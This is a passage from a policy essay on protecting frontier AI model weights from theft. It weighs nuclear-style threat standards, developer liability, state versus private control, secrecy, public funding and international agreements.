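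In the engineer's case, the developer could rightly say that it had no way of knowing about the zero-day, and the FBI could rightly say that the developer failed to notice nine days of outgoing data. A regulator would do better to check whether the developer had the required defences in place than to argue about how strong the attackers were, which may never be known.

Keeping the developer liable would also help. American nuclear operators generally have to pay for the harm that terrorists cause, even if the attackers were stronger than the DBT, so they have a financial reason to do more than the minimum. The comparison is imperfect because victims of a reactor accident know which reactor it was, while people harmed with stolen weights may not know which model was used.

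Moral hazard is also a poor argument for leaving things as they are. Most of the harm from a stolen model would already fall on the public, so developers have the same temptation to take too little care as they would under state protection. The public gets no protection in return, because no agency has promised to prevent that harm.

### Who would control the models?

A government that housed the most capable models could use them for surveillance or against its political opponents, and could keep them from everyone else. Ladish, who favours heavy government involvement, said he was "quite worried" about the state having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He wanted ways to hold the state to account but did not describe any.

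Less drastic proposals carry the same danger. Officials who can halt a training run could use that power to punish a company they dislike, and a government red team that finds a way to the weights would know how to take them. Amodei's proposed law would require a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials could not act arbitrarily or in secret. Courts could then check whether officials had followed that process. A separate rule could require testers to tell the developer about every flaw they found, instead of keeping some for later.

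Private control is also risky, because a few executives who face no election decide what the most powerful models do. But a company cannot arrest anyone or start a war, so it seems reasonable to demand stronger safeguards before handing the models to a government. The state can guard a building without getting the right to use what is inside, and a law could make this explicit.

### What would the public know?

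Security plans have to be partly secret, and secrecy can hide weak protection. If the engineer's theft succeeded, the developer would be embarrassed and the agencies would want to protect their sources, so both might keep quiet about it. Arnold, who wrote a book about US government secrecy, values transparency but thinks it cannot protect developers from espionage.

Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that developers take part in the existing American review voluntarily, but that the government can pressure them through contracts, research funding and export controls. The review could therefore become mandatory in practice without the openness and procedural protections that normally come with regulation.

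Mitch and colleagues offer a partial solution. Under their plan, the regulator would publish a yearly summary of common weaknesses without naming the developers that had them, but it could name developers that broke the rules. The NRC already publishes its enforcement actions against nuclear operators. A foreign intelligence service would learn something from a notice that a company had failed an inspection and had 30 days to fix the fault, but it could not plan a theft from it.

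### Should taxpayers pay?

Frontier developers can raise enormous sums, so it may seem unfair to spend tens of billions of dollars of public money on their security. Arnold calls such spending a "strategic co-investment" and says it would strengthen the leading developers financially. It could also give them an advantage over smaller competitors that did not get the money.

Defenders of public funding reply that the public gets much of the benefit. *AI Security Priorities* suggests sharing the cost, promising government purchases, or building facilities that several companies can use. Thiergart has proposed rewards that need not come out of a security budget, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a certain level of security. These rewards are still subsidies, and local residents might face higher bills or more intrusive construction as a result.

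The public benefit justifies some government spending, but not giving developers free data centres. Britain and France make nuclear operators pay most or all of the cost of the state forces stationed at their plants. A government that owned an SL5 facility could similarly charge the developers that used it, and spend its own money on the counterintelligence and testing that companies can't buy elsewhere.

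### What about developers in other countries?

Most of these proposals are designed for American companies and an American government with powerful intelligence agencies. A developer in a small country could have the same kind of engineer and the same unknown flaw, but its government might have no way to detect a major power's spies. If that government set a threshold and promised to deal with stronger attackers, the developer could rely very little on the promise.

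The government could ask an ally for warnings, but a developer cannot negotiate this by itself. *AI Security Priorities* points out that companies have no power to conduct foreign relations and that any lasting international approach will probably need agreements between governments. Such agreements could also set common security standards, as supporters of a minimum DBT want for plutonium. Without common standards, a spy who found American developers too well protected could steal a similar model from a company abroad.

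Agreement with China would be much harder, since each country suspects the other of wanting to steal its models. Some Chinese developers also publish their best weights, which then need no protection from theft. Even purely national rules would have to deal with foreign citizens, because many of the people who build American models are foreign. If the rules excluded them, American developers would lose people they depend on, and some of those people might take what they know to a competitor abroad.
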